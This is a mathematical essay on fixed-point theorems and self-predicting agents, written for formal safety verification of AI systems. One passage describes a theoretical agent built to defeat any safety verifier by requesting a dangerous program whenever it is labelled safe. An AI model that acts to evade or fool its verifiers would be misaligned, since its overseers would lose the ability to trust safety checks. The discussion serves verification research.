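# Fixed-point proofs that a consistent self-model exists, and what a safety verifier can do with them

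## Why a system that predicts itself can contradict itself

A self-model is the part of a mathematical model of the world that describes the behaviour of the agent doing the modelling, or of an agent whose safety someone wants to prove. Unlike a model of a planet, a self-model can change the thing it describes, because the agent may act on the prediction. A prediction that was right before anyone read it may therefore be wrong afterwards. Fixed-point theorems, the standard mathematical tool for this situation, give conditions under which at least one prediction stays true after the agent has reacted to it. Economists use them to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

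The question comes up in AI safety because of guaranteed-safe AI, a plan for proving AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes its three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, meets the specification relative to the world model.

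The proof used to take the most work. By October 2026 the AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). As such proofs become easier to produce, a guarantee depends more on its assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a verification company, already places the bottleneck in specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

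One of those assumptions is the self-model. In the formal version of the framework, the verifier takes the policy and the world model as separate inputs. That works well for an aircraft controller, since the aerodynamics stay the same when an engineer swaps one controller for another. It works less well when the world contains copies of the agent, or people who react to forecasts of what the agent will do. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and they expect it will often have to model human behaviour. They also mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to the vehicles. A model of those drivers has to include something about the policy being verified, since that is the policy they are used to.

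A world model can contain a description of the system's policy without contradiction. If neither the policy nor anyone else consults a prediction of the policy's behaviour, one can write the policy into the model and simulate the result. A contradiction can arise when the prediction affects the behaviour it predicts.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone has a perfect predictor, a procedure P that takes the source code of any program that outputs 0 or 1 and returns that output in advance. Now write a program D that does the following:

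1. Obtain a copy of its own source code, d.
2. Run P on d and get a prediction, 0 or 1.
3. Output the other number.

Let P(d) be P's prediction of what the system D will output, and let D output the opposite. If P(d) = 1, then D outputs 0, and if P(d) = 0, then D outputs 1. P is wrong either way, so there is no perfect predictor.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, justifies the first step. For any program with two inputs, there is a one-input program that behaves like the original with its own code as the first input. If P tries to predict D by simulating it, the simulation never ends, because D runs P, which simulates D again. P then makes no false prediction about D, but only because it makes no prediction about D at all.

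Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the construction to AI agents. Their agent is a fixed language model in a loop with a general-purpose computer, and it counts as unsafe if it ever requests a program from some dangerous class. For any algorithm f that always halts and labels every agent safe or unsafe, they build an agent h that runs f on h's own description. If the label is "safe", h requests a dangerous program, and if the label is "unsafe", it requests a harmless one, so f is wrong about h on every input.

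The proposition rules out a single algorithm that always answers and is always right, which is less of a problem for a verifier than the title suggests. Because h is constructed for a particular algorithm f, some other algorithm labels h correctly (one of "always say safe" and "always say unsafe" will do), and a verifier that can withhold judgement on h need not make an error. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows this, since its verifier returns a set of possible values for how well a policy meets the specification. The whole range from 0 to 1 is always a true answer, though an uninformative one. Franco and Gershenson also show that the question becomes decidable once the agent's context, values and running time have fixed bounds. It is then PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with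 the size of the input.

Giving the predictor more computing power does not help, because D needs only what P needs plus one extra step. A halting oracle does not solve the problem either. This is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop, which no program can do in general. A machine with this oracle can predict every ordinary program by checking whether the program stops and, if so, running it to the end. But Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that it cannot in general predict other machines that use the oracle. If D has the same oracle, it can run the oracle-assisted predictor on its own code and output the opposite. A stronger oracle could settle questions about machines with the halting oracle, but a new D with access to the stronger oracle would defeat that too.

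An agent that has access to a predictor of its own behavior can act against the prediction. Engineers can sometimes prevent this by keeping the prediction from the agent, but not when the agent plans by predicting its own copies, because it then runs the predictor itself.

The contradiction can also arise without an agent that refers to itself. In the game of Matching Pennies, which Fallenstein and colleagues use as their example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code and predict each other correctly. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that the first plays tails leads to a similar contradiction.

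### The liar sentence

Logicians knew this argument before there were programs to apply it to. Write Tr(⌜A⌝) for "the sentence A is true", where ⌜A⌝ is a name for A. A truth predicate ought to satisfy what logicians call the T-schema, for every sentence A of the language:

Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

Any language that can describe its own syntax also contains, by a construction that goes by the name of diagonalization, a sentence L that is equivalent to its own untruth:

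L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) derives a contradiction from a sentence L that is equivalent to the claim that L is not true. If L is true, then L holds by the T-schema, so L is not true. If L is not true, then L holds by the equivalence, so L is true by the T-schema. This contradiction is the basis of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent theory in classical logic that can describe its own sentences has a truth predicate that satisfies the T-schema for all of them.

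This is the earlier argument in different notation. The truth predicate replaces P, the liar sentence replaces D, and diagonalization replaces the recursion theorem. Calling L neither true nor false doesn't remove the contradiction, because a sentence that is neither is not true, which is what L states. Similarly, if a predictor answers "unknown" about D and D's code maps "unknown" to 1, then D always outputs 1, and the predictor has failed to predict a definite output. The same encyclopedia entry has a counterpart to Matching Pennies, a dialogue between two siblings. Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Max corresponds to the player who wants to match, and Agnes to the player who wants to differ.

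A theory can use provability in place of truth and stay consistent, but Löb's theorem then limits what the theory can prove about its own reliability.

### Fixed points

D defeats P because of how D responds to predictions. Define the response map f as the function from a prediction of behaviour to the behaviour that results once the agent, or the people around it, know the prediction. For D this is f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. A prediction that comes true is a fixed point of f, a value p with f(p) = p, and D's map has none. (Logicians also call the liar sentence a fixed point, because it is equivalent to the result of applying "not true" to itself. Diagonalization always supplies that sentence. The missing item is a truth value for it that survives the flip from true to false.)

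We can avoid the contradiction by letting the prediction be a probability p that the program outputs 1. Suppose a softened version of D reads p and outputs 1 with probability f(p) = 1 − p. Then p = 1/2 is a fixed point: if the prediction is 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2. When predictions can take any value from 0 to 1, every continuous f has a fixed point, because its graph runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge and must cross the diagonal, where f(p) = p.

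A consistent prediction may not exist if the system's response to predictions is discontinuous. Suppose a version of D always outputs 0 when p is at least 1/2 and always outputs 1 otherwise. The probability that it outputs 1 jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2 and never equals p, so again no prediction comes true. Allowing any mixture of the two outputs at exactly 1/2 makes a consistent prediction possible. Kakutani's theorem covers maps of this kind, which allow a set of responses at some points. Reflective oracles, which may answer at random in borderline cases, rely on the same fix. Fallenstein and colleagues work through a program that queries such an oracle about itself and returns the opposite, and the consistent solution is that it returns 1 half the time.

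A fixed point makes the prediction true, but the predicted behaviour can still be unsafe. If the safety specification requires that the program never output 0, then this consistent self-model describes a program that violates it half the time.

People who react to forecasts fit the same pattern. Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the share p of commuters who will take a certain bridge, and because commuters avoid crowds, the share who take it is 0.9 − 0.6p. If the city forecasts 90%, only 36% take the bridge, but a forecast of 56.25% turns out to be exactly right.

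### Four questions

A theorem that promises a fixed point answers one question about a self-model, and it is easy to credit it with answering more. There are four:

1. Existence: does any prediction of the agent's behaviour come true once the agent has reacted to it?
2. Uniqueness: is there only one such prediction?
3. Computability: can a program find it, and how accurately?
4. Conformity: does the agent that is actually running behave as that prediction describes?

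Suppose every car in a fleet runs the same policy and drives at whatever speed it predicts for the rest. The response map is f(v) = v, so every speed is a fixed point. A verifier whose world model puts the fleet at 50 km/h can correctly prove that no car exceeds 100 km/h. But a fleet at 150 km/h is just as consistent with the policy, so the proof's conclusion depends on which fixed point the world model uses.

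Conformity can fail even when the other three answers are fully satisfactory. The softened D has exactly one fixed point, 1/2, which takes one line of algebra to find. But if the forecaster starts at 0.9 and always publishes the last frequency it observed, the program responds to 0.9 with 0.1 and to 0.1 with 0.9, so the forecasts alternate between those two values forever. The same procedure on the bridge gives 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.49 and so on, converging to 0.5625. An existence theorem guarantees a fixed point in both cases, but whether the running system reaches it depends on how the system makes and revises its predictions, which the theorem does not cover.

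### What it means to compute a self-model

Computability comes in grades, and the differences decide what a verifier can do with a fixed point once a theorem has promised one.

Here, a quantity is computable if some program halts and returns it exactly. The bridge forecast is computable because solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives the fraction 9/16.

A quantity is computable to any chosen precision if some program, given an error tolerance, halts and returns a number within that tolerance of the quantity. For example, the cosine function (with angles in radians) has a fixed point near 0.739085, where cos x = x. Since cos x − x is positive at 0 and negative at 1, a program can approximate the fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half where the sign changes, until the interval is as small as required. The program never finishes printing the digits, but this rarely matters.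 It can matter when the quantity is compared with a sharp threshold. If the quantity is exactly 1/2, a program that has only approximations cannot determine from any finite number of them whether the quantity is above, below or equal to 1/2.

A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of guesses that eventually become accurate, with no known bound on when. The classic example is whether a given program ever stops. Let the n-th guess be "yes" if the program has stopped within n steps and "no" otherwise. The guesses change at most once and end up right. But a "no" may still change, and no general method can compute how long to wait before trusting it, because that method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

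Some self-models are in this last class, including the construction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), where players avoid an infinite regress of reasoning about each other's reasoning by sharing one reflective oracle. The guaranteed-safe framework allows verifiers that never finish and only produce better and better estimates. But Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and they give a 6 to those that only converge in the limit. For strong guarantees they want at least an 8, which requires a formula for how much the verifier has covered at any given time. A limit-computable self-model comes with no such formula, so a verifier that relies on its current guess may be relying on a wrong one, and nothing in the computation would reveal the error.

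## Fixed-point theorems and the conditions they need

A program can only close in on a consistent prediction if there is one. For predictions made up of finitely many numbers, the basic guarantee is a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century:

If X is a non-empty, compact and convex subset of n-dimensional space, then every continuous map from X to itself has a fixed point.

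In ordinary space, a compact set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 1 has both properties, and so does the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of actions. Predictions expressed as probabilities therefore meet the conditions on X. The remaining condition, continuity, depends on how the agent or the public responds.

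### A forecast that comes true

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of the share of a party's supporters who will vote, and supporters who expect a high turnout are more inclined to stay at home. Let the resulting turnout be

g(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

The map from a published forecast p to the turnout 0.8 − 0.5p is continuous and sends every forecast between 0 and 1 to a turnout between 0.3 and 0.8, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p gives p = 8/15, or about 0.533. If the pollster publishes a forecast of 53.3%, turnout will be about 53.3%.

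The argument about crossing the diagonal is a complete proof for a single number, but two numbers require a different proof. With two numbers, the graph is a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional cube, and the counterpart of the diagonal is a two-dimensional plane, which does not divide the cube into two sides (Nachbar 2022, *Fixed Point Theorems*). Brouwer's proof therefore has to rule out a surface that winds around the plane without touching it.

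Economists were the first to apply these theorems to forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (on prices) and Herbert Simon (on elections) replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) restates the 1954 argument in terms of a response map.

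Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result is conditional. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes their conclusion that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is possible. A private prediction is one that nobody affected by it sees. Grunberg and Modigliani also thought that boundedness and continuity normally hold in the world that social scientists forecast.

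Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out, however, that their forecaster must know the whole response map, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the turnout example, if only half as many supporters react to the forecast, the map becomes 0.8 − 0.25p and the correct forecast is 64%. A pollster who still publishes 53.3% will see a turnout of 66.7%. Palacio-Vera also found a case where the assumption about private prediction is unnecessary. If everyone fully believes the forecaster and does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a correct public forecast can exist where a correct private one does not.

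*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) gives less reason for optimism about the real world. In its model of general equilibrium under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to be about a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast until the corrections converge. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they called this a tempting mistake. The theorem concerns a single forecast that is right when published, which can exist even if the corrections never settle, as with the map 1 − p.

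The cosmologist John Barrow objected, in a letter to the *Times Higher Education*, that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. He is right about exact forecasts. Suppose the party has 1,000 supporters, the pollster forecasts that N of them will vote, and the number who do is 800 − N/2, with halves rounded up. A forecast of 533 produces 534 votes, a forecast of 534 produces 533, and no other whole number does better. But the error is only one vote among 1,000 supporters, which few pollsters would mind. The objection matters more for smaller groups, and for one agent with one yes-or-no choice the error can be as large as possible.

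### When the response jumps

The version of D that jumps at p = 1/2 describes an agent that acts exactly when its predicted probability of acting is below 1/2. Brouwer's theorem does not apply to this discontinuous function, and no prediction of the agent's behavior is consistent.

Some discontinuous agents still have consistent predictions. An agent that acts exactly when the prediction is at least 1/2 responds discontinuously, but 0 and 1 are both consistent predictions of its behaviour. Nachbar notes that in one dimension the problem comes from downward jumps. Every weakly increasing map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, however many jumps it has. So continuity is sufficient but not necessary, and contrarian agents are the ones that need something else to guarantee a fixed point.

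Shizuo Kakutani supplied it in 1941. His theorem is about set-valued maps, which send each point p to a set F(p) of allowed responses. A fixed point is a p that belongs to its own set F(p). Kakutani's theorem guarantees one under these conditions:

- The domain X is a non-empty, compact and convex subset of n-dimensional space, and every F(p) is a subset of X.
- Every F(p) is non-empty.
- Every F(p) is convex.
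- F has a closed graph: if predictions pₖ approach p, and allowed responses qₖ in F(pₖ) approach q, then q is in F(p).

For the contrarian agent, let F(p) = {1} for p below 1/2, F(p) = {0} for p above 1/2, and F(1/2) = [0,1]. All the conditions now hold, and the only fixed point is 1/2, which lies in F(1/2).

The hypotheses force this repair. Predictions just below 1/2 have response 1 and predictions just above have response 0, so a closed graph must include both responses at p = 1/2. Convexity then requires every value in between.

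An empty domain contains no fixed point. For each of the other conditions, the table has a counterexample that satisfies all the remaining hypotheses. The examples for compactness, convex values and the closed graph are Nachbar's.

| Missing condition | Map | Why there is no fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Compact domain | p ↦ (p + 1)/2 on the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 | The equation p = (p + 1)/2 has only the solution 1, which is outside the domain |
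| Convex domain | p ↦ 1 − p on the two-point set {0, 1} | The map swaps the two points |
| Non-empty values | {1} for p ≤ 1/4, {0} for p ≥ 3/4, no allowed response in between | Where there is a response, it is far from p |
| Convex values | {1} below 1/2, {0, 1} at 1/2, {0} above | 1/2 is not in {0, 1} |
| Closed graph | {1} below 1/2, {0} from 1/2 upwards | The response is always 0 or 1, and never equal to p |

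The row for convex domains describes the original program D. When the only possible predictions are 0 and 1, every map is continuous, but the theorem still fails because there are no predictions between them. In the row for non-empty values, the agent returns no answer to some predictions, which can happen with a program that might never halt.

### The agent has to randomise at the right rate

Allowing the whole interval at p = 1/2 means assuming that the agent acts with exactly the probability the fixed point needs, strictly between 0 and 1, when the prediction is exactly at its threshold.

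With the threshold at 1/2, an agent that flips a fair coin at the threshold makes the prediction 1/2 correct. Suppose the threshold is instead 0.3, so that the agent acts when the prediction is below 0.3 and doesn't act when it is above. The only fixed point of the filled-in map is then 0.3, and that prediction is correct only if the agent responds to it by acting with probability 0.3. If the agent flips a fair coin there instead, it acts with probability 0.5, and no prediction is correct. The agent's preferences don't favor 0.3 over any other probability, because at the threshold it is indifferent between acting and not acting.

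An ordinary program that compares p with 0.3 usually breaks ties deterministically. In that case the set-valued map describes a different agent, and the theorem does not apply to the program. The coin must also be hidden from the predictor. If the program's random numbers come from a generator whose seed the predictor can read, the predictor can work out whether the program will act on this occasion, and the original contradiction returns.

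Even an agent that randomises at ties behaves as predicted only if the prediction is exact. A forecast of 0.299 makes the agent with threshold 0.3 act every time, and a forecast of 0.301 makes it never act. Real systems may do better if their response is steep but continuous. Suppose the agent acts with probability 1/(1 + exp((p − 0.3)/0.01)), which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the forecast p rises past 0.3. Brouwer's theorem then applies, no tie is needed, and the fixed point is about 0.308.

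Another option is to randomise the forecast and leave the agent unchanged. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist but gave no method for finding them. He provides an efficient method that works for any response to the forecast, including discontinuous ones, as long as outcomes stay in a bounded range. The method converts an online algorithm that keeps its forecasts calibrated, even against outcomes chosen by an adversary, into a single randomised forecaster. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed responses.

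The forecasts are correct in a weaker sense, however. Perdomo fixes a collection of test functions c and requires that the average of c(p)(y − p), where y is the outcome, be close to zero for each of them. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability for the agent with threshold 1/2. The agent acts after every 0.49 and never after 0.51, so each forecast is wrong by 0.51, even though the average forecast and the average behaviour are both 1/2. A test function that varies smoothly gives the two forecasts almost the same weight, so the errors nearly cancel, but one that separates forecasts below 1/2 from the rest detects them. A verifier that needs to know what the agent does after a particular prediction learns little from such a forecaster. Perdomo also shows that, for some response maps, forecasts can pass all the tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

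### Nash equilibrium as a fixed point

When several agents predict each other, the prediction is a list of probability distributions, one for each player. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used Kakutani's theorem to prove that some such list is consistent with every player choosing a best reply to it. The game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, and players may mix their strategies at random. The proof runs as follows:

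1. Let X be the set of all lists of mixed strategies, one per player. It is a product of sets of probability distributions, so it is non-empty, compact and convex.
2. For a list s, let F(s) be the set of lists in which every player's strategy is a best reply to what the others do in s. Nash's word for such a list is that it "counters" s.
3. F(s) is non-empty, because a player's expected payoff is a continuous function on a compact set and so reaches its maximum somewhere.
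4. F(s) is convex, because if two strategies both earn the maximum, any mixture of them earns it too.
5. F has a closed graph, because payoffs vary continuously with the strategies. If tₖ is a best reply to sₖ for every k, and both sequences converge, the limit of the tₖ is a best reply to the limit of the sₖ.
6. By Kakutani's theorem some s lies in F(s). Every player in s is already playing a best reply to the others, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

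In Matching Pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second player choose heads. The first player, who wins when the coins match, should play heads if q > 1/2 and tails if q < 1/2, and may do anything if q = 1/2. The second player should do the reverse in response to p. If p were above 1/2, then q would be 0, and then p would be 0, a contradiction. A value of p below 1/2 fails in the same way, and the only fixed point is p = q = 1/2.

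The equilibrium has the same weakness as the contrarian agent. Against an opponent who plays heads half the time, every strategy has the same expected payoff, so neither player has a reason of their own to mix evenly, though each must do so to keep the other indifferent. The theorem proves that the mixtures are consistent with each other but doesn't explain why a player would adopt them. Nash also remarked that the players' payoffs may differ between two equilibria of the same game.

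### Infinitely many predictions

Kakutani's original theorem covers lists of finitely many numbers. A system that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language needs an infinite list, with one entry per sentence, and so does an oracle that answers questions about every possible machine. A finite list is enough for a finite set of queries that refer only to one another, provided there is a bound on how many queries each machine makes. For this case, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an oracle from a Nash equilibrium of a finite game.

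The difficulty is that compactness becomes harder to get. In finitely many dimensions every closed and bounded set is compact. In infinitely many dimensions this is false, and Brouwer's theorem fails along with it. Take infinite sequences x = (x₁, x₂, ...) whose squares add up to at most 1, and write ‖x‖² for the sum of the squares. Define

f(x) = (√(1 − ‖x‖²), x₁, x₂, x₃, ...).

This map is continuous, and the squares of the entries of f(x) add up to 1. A fixed point would therefore have ‖x‖ = 1, which makes its first entry 0. Its second entry equals its first, its third equals its second, and so on, so all entries are 0, which contradicts ‖x‖ = 1. The map has no fixed point even though its domain is closed, bounded and convex.

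The standard solution is to change what counts as close by using the product topology, where a sequence of probability assignments converges if the probability of each sentence converges, even if the speeds differ. By Tychonoff's theorem, the set of all assignments of numbers in [0,1] to a list of sentences is compact in this topology.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Kakutani's result to locally convex Hausdorff spaces, and Ky Fan proved the same extension in the same year. In these spaces, any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and every neighbourhood of zero contains a convex one. Infinite lists of numbers with the product topology form such a space. The domain must be a non-empty, compact and convex subset of the space, and F must still have non-empty convex values and a closed graph. Glicksberg used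 the theorem to prove that games with infinitely many strategies have equilibria when the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs continuous.

A looser standard for when two probability assignments are close makes it harder for an agent's response to be continuous. Suppose an agent acts with a probability equal to the largest probability it assigns to any sentence on an infinite list. Let the n-th assignment give probability 1 to the n-th sentence and 0 to all the others. Each sentence's probability is eventually 0, so the assignments converge to the one that gives 0 to everything. The agent's response is 1 for every assignment in the sequence but 0 at the limit, so it is not continuous. A response is continuous if it depends on only finitely many sentences and varies continuously with their probabilities.

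### Why the proofs do not locate the fixed point

One can find the fixed point of the turnout forecast by solving an equation or by searching. On a grid of tenths, g(0.5) = 0.55 is above the forecast of 0.5 and g(0.6) = 0.5 is below the forecast of 0.6, so the fixed point lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and the search can continue inside that interval.

The proof of Brouwer's theorem that Nachbar presents begins in a similar way. For predictions over three actions, the domain is a triangle, and each prediction is a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. The proof divides the triangle into small triangles and labels each corner with an action whose probability the response map lowers there. By Sperner's lemma, a counting argument, an odd number of small triangles carry all three labels, so at least one does. In such a triangle, each of the three probabilities falls at one of the corners.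 If smaller and smaller triangles of this kind close in on a single point, continuity implies that none of the probabilities rises there. Since they still add up to 1, none falls either, and the point is fixed.

The difficulty is getting the triangles to converge to a point. When the grid is refined, a small triangle with all three labels need not contain another such triangle, so successive grids can produce triangles in quite different places. Compactness guarantees that some subsequence converges, but it gives no rule for choosing that subsequence and no bound on how far along it one must go.

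The proofs of the more general theorems inherit this and take further limits. Nachbar proves Kakutani's theorem by finding continuous maps whose graphs lie ever closer to the graph of F, applying Brouwer's theorem to each, and again passing to a convergent subsequence of the fixed points. Glicksberg approximates the infinite-dimensional domain by finite-dimensional pieces, applies Kakutani's theorem to each, and takes an accumulation point of the fixed points.

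Stopping at a fine grid gives a prediction that is nearly consistent, and Herbert Scarf turned a related proof into an algorithm that does this. But a nearly consistent prediction may be far from any consistent one. Suppose the response to a prediction p is p + 0.001, capped at 1. At p = 0, the residual (the distance between the prediction and the behaviour it produces) is only 0.001, but the only fixed point is p = 1. Finding a fixed point is much easier when the response map always shrinks the distance between two predictions by at least a fixed factor, as g does with a factor of one half. Banach's contraction theorem then guarantees a single fixed point that repeated forecasting approaches. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems apply without this condition but do not provide such a procedure.

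## Probability predicates that describe themselves

The program D no longer defeats its predictor once the prediction can be a probability, and using probabilities also avoids the contradiction in the liar sentence. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, shows that a system can assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about those same probabilities, and describe those probabilities correctly to within any margin of error, however small. The draft grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group.

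MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* explains the motivation for a probability predicate that describes itself. The most popular response to Tarski's theorem is to discuss a language's truth only in a stronger language, so no language can discuss its own truth. Another is to leave the liar sentence undefined, but then no predicate in the language can pick out the undefined sentences, and many harmless statements about the language itself are undefined too. Giving a sentence a probability between 0 and 1 provides more information than labeling it "undefined".

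### Coherent probabilities

Let L be a formal language that can describe its own sentences and has names for the rational numbers, and let T be a consistent theory in L, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let P be a function that assigns a number to every sentence of L. A theory is complete if it contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ. P is coherent if there is a probability distribution over complete consistent theories such that, for every φ, P(φ) is the probability that a theory drawn from the distribution contains φ. For example, if P is coherent, with P(φ) = 0.7 and P(ψ) = 0.5, then P(φ ∧ ψ) must lie between 0.2 and 0.5.

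The draft gives three conditions that are easier to check:

- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology.
- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guide to the draft, noticed that these three conditions are not quite enough, because a function that puts weight 2 on one complete theory and weight −1 on another satisfies them all. It is enough to also require that P takes values from 0 to 1 and gives logically equivalent sentences the same value.

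One can then recover the distribution from P by building a theory at random. For each sentence in a list of all sentences, one adds either the sentence or its negation, with the probability that P assigns to it conditional on what the theory already contains. The theory has nonzero probability at every stage, so it is never contradictory, and the finished theory is complete and consistent. It contains φ with probability P(φ).

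Extend L to a language L′ by adding a symbol for P. P(φ) is the number the function assigns to φ. P('φ') is an expression of L′ that combines the new symbol with a name for the sentence φ. The quotation marks form that name, as the corner brackets do in the T-schema. The symbol is a self-model, and the function is the behaviour it should describe. Coherence alone doesn't make the two match, because a coherent P can assign probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to the sentence P('φ') = 1.

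### The two-way principle fails

The natural way to make them match is a reflection principle that works in both directions. For all sentences φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

So the probability of φ lies between a and b exactly when the system is certain that it does, where "certain" just means that P gives the sentence probability 1. No coherent P satisfies this. Diagonalization supplies a sentence G with

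G ⇔ P('G') < 1,

and G has no possible probability:

1. If P(G) < 1, the principle read from left to right makes the system certain that P('G') < 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.
2. If P(G) = 1, the system is certain of G and therefore certain that P('G') < 1. The principle read from right to left then gives P(G) < 1.

(In both steps a can be −1, so that the lower bound does no work.)

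*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the seemingly milder rule that any sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1. Adding this rule to a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate also produces an inconsistency, through the same sentence G.

### The one-way principle and the 0.3 sentence

Each step of the refutation uses one direction of the principle. Christiano and colleagues kept the first:

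if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Step 1 still works, so P(G) = 1, but step 2 fails. The system assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P('G') < 1. For every rational number r below 1, it also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('G') > r, so its error about P('G') is smaller than any positive fraction.

The direction they kept implies a slightly weaker form of the one they lost. If the system gives any positive probability to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were above b, the system would be certain that P('φ') was above b, so it would give a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b probability 0. The same holds for values below a. So if a system is certain that its probability for φ lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.4, the true value must lie in that range, but it could be exactly 0.2 or 0.4.

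Now lower the threshold and let G be a sentence with

G ⇔ P('G') < 0.3.

If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to P('G') > 0.3 and therefore probability 0 to G. If P(G) were below 0.3, it would assign probability 1 to P('G') < 0.3 and therefore probability 1 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) = 0.3.

What does the system believe about this number?

- It is certain that P('G') lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and in every other interval with rational endpoints around 0.3.
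- It gives probability 0.3 to P('G') < 0.3, since that sentence is equivalent to G, and so gives 0.7 to P('G') ≥ 0.3.
- It is not certain that P('G') = 0.3. If it were, it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.

The agent with threshold 0.3 needed a coin with exactly the right bias to make the same prediction come true. Here the system's uncertainty about itself replaces the coin. The system doesn't know which side of 0.3 its own probability is on, and it assigns exactly 30% probability to the lower side.

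Of the theories drawn, 30% contain the sentence P('G') < 0.3 along with the sentence 0.3 − 1/n < P('G') for every ordinary whole number n. In those theories the gap between P('G') and 0.3 is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. This infinite list of conditions is consistent by the compactness theorem of first-order logic (a set of sentences is consistent if all its finite subsets are), because any finite set of the conditions is satisfied by some ordinary number.

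### The existence proof

So far, the argument shows only what P(G) must be if a P that satisfies the one-way principle exists. A proof that such a P exists must handle all sentences of L′ together.

1. Let A be the set of coherent assignments over L′ that give probability 1 to every sentence of T.
2. A is non-empty. Take a model of T, interpret the new symbol in any way at all, and give probability 1 to the sentences true in the model and 0 to the rest.
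3. A is convex, because a mixture of two probability distributions over theories is another one.
4. A is compact. Every condition for membership is an equation or inequality about finitely many sentences, and it survives when the probabilities converge sentence by sentence. A is therefore a closed subset of the space of all assignments of numbers in [0,1], which is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.
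5. For an assignment P in A, collect its reflection axioms: all sentences a < P('φ') < b such that a < P(φ) < b really holds. Call this set R(P). Let F(P) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every sentence in R(P).
6. F(P) is non-empty. Any finite part of R(P) mentions finitely many sentences and is true if the symbol takes suitable rational values for them, so it is consistent with T. By the compactness theorem all of R(P) is consistent with T, and some model satisfies both.
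7. F(P) is convex, because a mixture of two assignments that are certain of a sentence is certain of it too.
8. F has a closed graph. Suppose Pₖ converges to P, each Qₖ lies in F(Pₖ), and Qₖ converges to Q. Take any axiom a < P('φ') < b in R(P). Since P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₖ(φ) for all large k. Then Qₖ gives the axiom probability 1 for all large k, and so does Q.
9. By Kakutani's theorem, in the infinite-dimensional form due to Glicksberg and Fan, some P lies in F(P). This P gives probability 1 to all its own reflection axioms, which is the one-way principle.

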